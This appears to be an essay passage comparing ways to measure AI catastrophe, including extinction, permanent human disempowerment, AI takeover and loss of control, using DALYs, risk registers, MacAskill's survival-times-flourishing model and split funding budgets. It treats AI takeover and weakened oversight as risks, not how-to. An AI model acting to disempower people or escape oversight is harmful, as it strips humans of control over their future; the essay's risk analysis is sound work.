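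In February 2026 a minister was asked in a parliamentary question whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister replied in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), that a separate AI Risk Register, kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, already includes them. So the British government records loss of control in a different document from pandemics and power cuts. Gradual disempowerment fits the definition of a chronic risk quite well. A sudden takeover is much more like an acute risk, and it is hard to see how a minister could compare a takeover with a pandemic when the two are in separate registers with no common scale.

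### Three endpoints without a common scale

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that it is a mistake to put every AI catastrophe on one scale of damage. They describe three separate endpoints: human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment. They point out that a healthy population could be permanently disempowered, while a disaster that killed billions might leave the survivors able to rebuild.

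They describe the state of the world with three entries, written as:

(biological survival, civilisational capacity, human agency)

The third entry, agency, runs from 0 (no meaningful influence over the future) to 1 (strong influence). Sienicki and Sienicki stress that nobody has calibrated this scale and that the three entries need not share a unit. An analyst therefore can't add them up, and better health in the healthy but powerless world can't offset its low agency score.

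They also keep the state of the world separate from the chance that a loss is permanent. A country under military occupation may have very little agency this year but a good chance of getting it back, while a country that has slowly handed its decisions to AI systems may still have plenty of influence but be very likely to lose it for good. Evidence that a loss is severe or has lasted a long time is not enough to show that it is permanent.

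An analyst can't calculate the chance of avoiding every endpoint from the separate chances alone. Suppose that, after a serious AI failure, people have a 90 percent chance of avoiding each of three endpoints. Multiplying the three figures gives a 73 percent chance of avoiding them all, but the correct figure is 90 percent if the endpoints always occur together and 70 percent if no two ever do.

Sienicki and Sienicki divide the total risk into two parts:

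total risk = chance of a catastrophe × chance that it leads to an endpoint + chance of reaching an endpoint without a catastrophe

"Catastrophe" here means a specific civilisation-scale disaster. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of such a disaster and, if one happens, a 20 percent chance that it leads to one of the three endpoints. Together these give a 2 percent chance. If there is also a 3 percent chance that people gradually lose control without any such disaster, the total is 5 percent. An analyst who looked only at disasters would miss more than half of that total.

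Under this formula, a policy can also make humanity safer while lowering the recovery rate. For example, if better defences halve the chance of a catastrophe from 10 percent to 5 percent but mostly prevent the milder ones, the overall chance of a catastrophe that leads to an endpoint might fall only from 2 percent to 1.5 percent. The share of catastrophes that lead to an endpoint would then rise from 20 percent to 30 percent, so anyone who tracked only the recovery rate would think that things had got worse.

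This is the clearest account of disempowerment among the alternatives to DALYs, but its endpoints don't include suffering, so billions of tormented digital minds would make no difference to the result. It is also unclear how to classify a dictator with loyal AI systems, because Sienicki and Sienicki leave open how to describe human influence when some people have complete control of the future and nearly all the rest have none. The account treats extinction as an event without assigning it a size, which avoids but doesn't settle the dispute about whether possible people count.

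A funder choosing between two good proposals would also want to know whether a 1 percent cut in the risk of extinction is better than a 2 percent cut in the risk of disempowerment. The three entries provide no way to make that comparison, but they do suggest more modest things to measure now, such as how often supervisors detect dangerous behaviour in time to stop it, and whether an institution can still replace an AI system it depends on. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest that several such measures may be more informative than a single score, because economic benefits could grow while oversight weakened.

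### The share of future value lost

MacAskill takes the opposite approach and puts everything on one scale. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), the first essay in a series he led, measures a catastrophe by how much of the best achievable future it would destroy. The formula, set out more fully in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), is:

expected value of the future ≈ S × F

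S, for surviving, is the chance of getting through this century without a catastrophe that leaves the future with almost no value. F, for flourishing, is how good the future would then be on average. On this scale, 0 is the extinction of all life that originated on Earth, and 1 is the best feasible future, defined as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things might go.

MacAskill's illustration uses an 80 percent chance of survival and a future that is 10 percent as good as it could be. Removing all risk of catastrophe would add 20 percentage points to the chance of a 10 percent future:

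0.2 × 0.1 = 2 percent of the best feasible future

Making the future as good as possible, without changing the risk, would add:

0.8 × 0.9 = 72 percent

The second gain is 36 times the first. Raising F from just 10 to 12.5 percent would do as much good as removing every risk to survival. Forethought's other examples show how much depends on the inputs:

| Chance of surviving | Value of the future if we do | Gain from removing all catastrophes | Gain from a perfect future | Ratio |
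|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25% | 90.25% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 98.01% | 9,801 |

MacAskill and Moorhouse get an estimate as low as 10 percent for a future without catastrophes because they model the value of the future as a product of many factors, such as how people treat digital minds and how they divide the resources of space. If there are ten factors and people get each one 80 percent right, the product is about 11 percent.

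This scale can represent all four of the outcomes that DALYs miss. Extinction counts as the loss of everything, including the lives of everyone who would have been born. Forethought counts permanent disempowerment as a failure to survive, so the healthy but powerless world scores close to 0, unless its AI rulers build something valuable. Lock-in and vast suffering lower F. The resulting ranking is almost the reverse of the DALY ranking. The 8 billion healthy lives that made the powerless world look so good in DALYs add little to its score here, because they are a tiny part of a very long future.

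The essay *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the formula can never produce a future worse than extinction, because it multiplies factors between 0 and 1, though people could easily create such a future by spreading suffering animals through space or mistreating digital minds. If F were −0.1, an 80 percent chance of survival would make the future worth −0.08, and certain survival would make it worth −0.1, so work to prevent extinction would do harm. Forethought explicitly assumes that F is positive.

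The two factors are also connected. Forethought gives the example of a world that is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, it has a 2 percent risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19 percent. If it is badly run, the risk is 38 percent and the future is worth 1 percent. If somebody prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, the world has a 95 percent chance of being badly run. The future they save is then worth 1.9 percent on average, about a fifth of the value the simple formula gives.

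The deeper criticism is that nobody can use the unit without first taking sides in moral philosophy. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live freely and very happily, with no war and hardly any suffering. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* distinguishes "easygoing" moral views, on which many futures come close to the best, from "fussy" ones, on which very few do. An easygoing liberal might score the common-sense utopia above 0.9. On the total view, a galaxy full of flourishing people could be billions of times better, so the same utopia would score almost 0, in the same part of the scale as extinction.

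MacAskill and Moorhouse use gambles to define how much a future is worth. A future is worth less than half as much as the best one if getting it for certain would be worse than a gamble with equal chances of the best future and extinction. They accept that if they are right about how rare excellent futures are, people should prefer a 60 percent chance of the best future and a 40 percent chance of extinction to many futures that would seem wonderful. They admit that this isn't intuitive, and most of the 8 billion people who would face the 40 percent chance of extinction would probably object more strongly.

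A DALY table also rests on moral assumptions, but people of different religions can usually agree on how many children died of malaria, whereas they might never agree on the best feasible future. MacAskill partly accepts this, since he thinks people have almost no idea what that future would be like. He proposes aiming for "viatopia", a society with little existential risk, many moral outlooks and many options still open, from which people could work out what future to pursue. The proposal relies on option value, and a government could aim for viatopia without scoring any possible future.

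### Separate budgets

A funder that can't decide how many DALYs a lost democracy is worth can avoid the comparison. It can set aside one sum for health and another for the long-term future, and choose projects within each by a different measure.

In 2018, Open Philanthropy, a large American funder that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, expected to divide its money among several "buckets", each reflecting a different outlook on what matters. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran it, wrote in *Update on Cause Prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (2018) that he expected buckets focused on the long-term future to get at least half the money, and something like 10 percent to go to straightforward charity, such as GiveWell's recommended health programmes. He thought a single measure for everything would depend too much on contestable judgments about animals and the distant future.

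For example, a funder considering both shelters and AI monitoring would pay for the shelters from a health budget and the monitoring from a budget for keeping human control. The funder can do this without deciding whether a year without control counts as losing 0.3 of a healthy year, 0.18 or nothing.

But the way the funder divides the money still implies an exchange rate. Suppose that the last million dollars in the health budget averts 10,000 DALYs, and the last million in the control budget lowers the chance of a permanent dictatorship by one in a million. With 8 billion people and 40 years, the second saves an expected 320,000 person-years from dictatorship. If the funder thinks it has divided the money correctly, it is treating these two results as equally good:

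10,000 DALYs ÷ 320,000 person-years ≈ 0.03

That is 11 days of healthy life for each year under a dictator. Anyone who thinks the loss is 0.3 should want to move money from the health budget to the control budget. The funder may answer that it has two budgets because it doesn't know how large the loss is. If work on dictatorship turns out to be useless, the funder will still have paid for mosquito nets. Separate budgets are a reasonable way to limit the damage from being wrong, but the most important decision, how to divide the money, still depends on judgment or bargaining.

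The approach also helps only with outcomes that somebody has given a budget. A funder with one budget for health and another for human control would spend nothing on digital minds.

### Comparing the candidates

| Measure | Where the values come from | Permanent disempowerment | Value lock-in | Vast suffering | People never born |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALYs | Surveys about health | No | Only its effects on health | Humans only, never worse than death | No |
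| ICECAP-A | 413 British adults | Only if people lose personal independence | Yes, if the analyst adds up the years | Humans only, never worse than death | No |
| Wellbeing-years | People's ratings of their own lives | Only if people mind | Only if people mind, added up over the years | Yes, down to the bottom of the scale | Only if the analyst adds them |
| UK National Risk Register | Officials' and experts' scores | No, a separate AI register covers it | No | Humans only, up to a score of 5 | No |
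| Three endpoints | Judgment, with no agreed scale | Yes | Unclear if a few humans rule | No | As an event, without a size |
| Share of future value | A moral view and long-range forecasts | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the scale goes below 0 | Yes, on most views that count them |
| Separate budgets | A different measure for each budget | If it has a budget | If it has a budget | If it has a budget | If it has a budget |

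The measures that cover the most outcomes have the least evidence behind them. Flynn and colleagues can report how 413 people answered their questions, but nobody can observe the 99.99th percentile of possible futures.

### The case for keeping DALYs narrow

Defenders of DALYs can argue that a measure people can check is worth more than one that covers everything, and that DALYs are unusually easy to check. Researchers can compare a ministry's figure for malaria deaths with hospital records, household surveys and the next census. When the Chinese government hid the famine of 1959 to 1961, demographers later used census data to work out that tens of millions of people had died, but they couldn't have reconstructed how free the survivors felt.

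DALYs are also fairly hard to manipulate. A government can raise a wellbeing score by frightening people into giving positive answers, but it can lower the count of deaths only by preventing deaths or concealing them. Disability weights are easier to change, as the changes in the weight for hearing loss showed, but rewording the description of a health state doesn't affect the part of the world's DALYs that comes from early death, which is about 65 percent.

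Adding more to the measure could make it easier to abuse and harder to agree on. If freedom, stability and achievement counted alongside health, a government could close rural clinics and claim that greater national stability made up for the children who died as a result. Donors who disagreed about politics would also start to disagree about whether malaria was getting worse. At present, a socialist and a libertarian can use the same table to decide where to send vaccines, and that agreement has probably saved many lives.

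A measure can stay narrow without other harms being ignored. The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) is limited to threats to health and describes itself as complementing the National Risk Register. Similarly, epidemiologists don't have to quantify damage to democracy, as long as someone else is responsible for addressing it.

People can check DALYs, which is a strong reason to use them to compare diseases but a much weaker reason to use them for AI catastrophe. Researchers can audit deaths that have happened, but not the expected deaths from an AI takeover, which depend on guesses. Someone who values DALYs mainly because people can check them therefore has good reason to leave all AI takeovers out of the table, including those that kill people.
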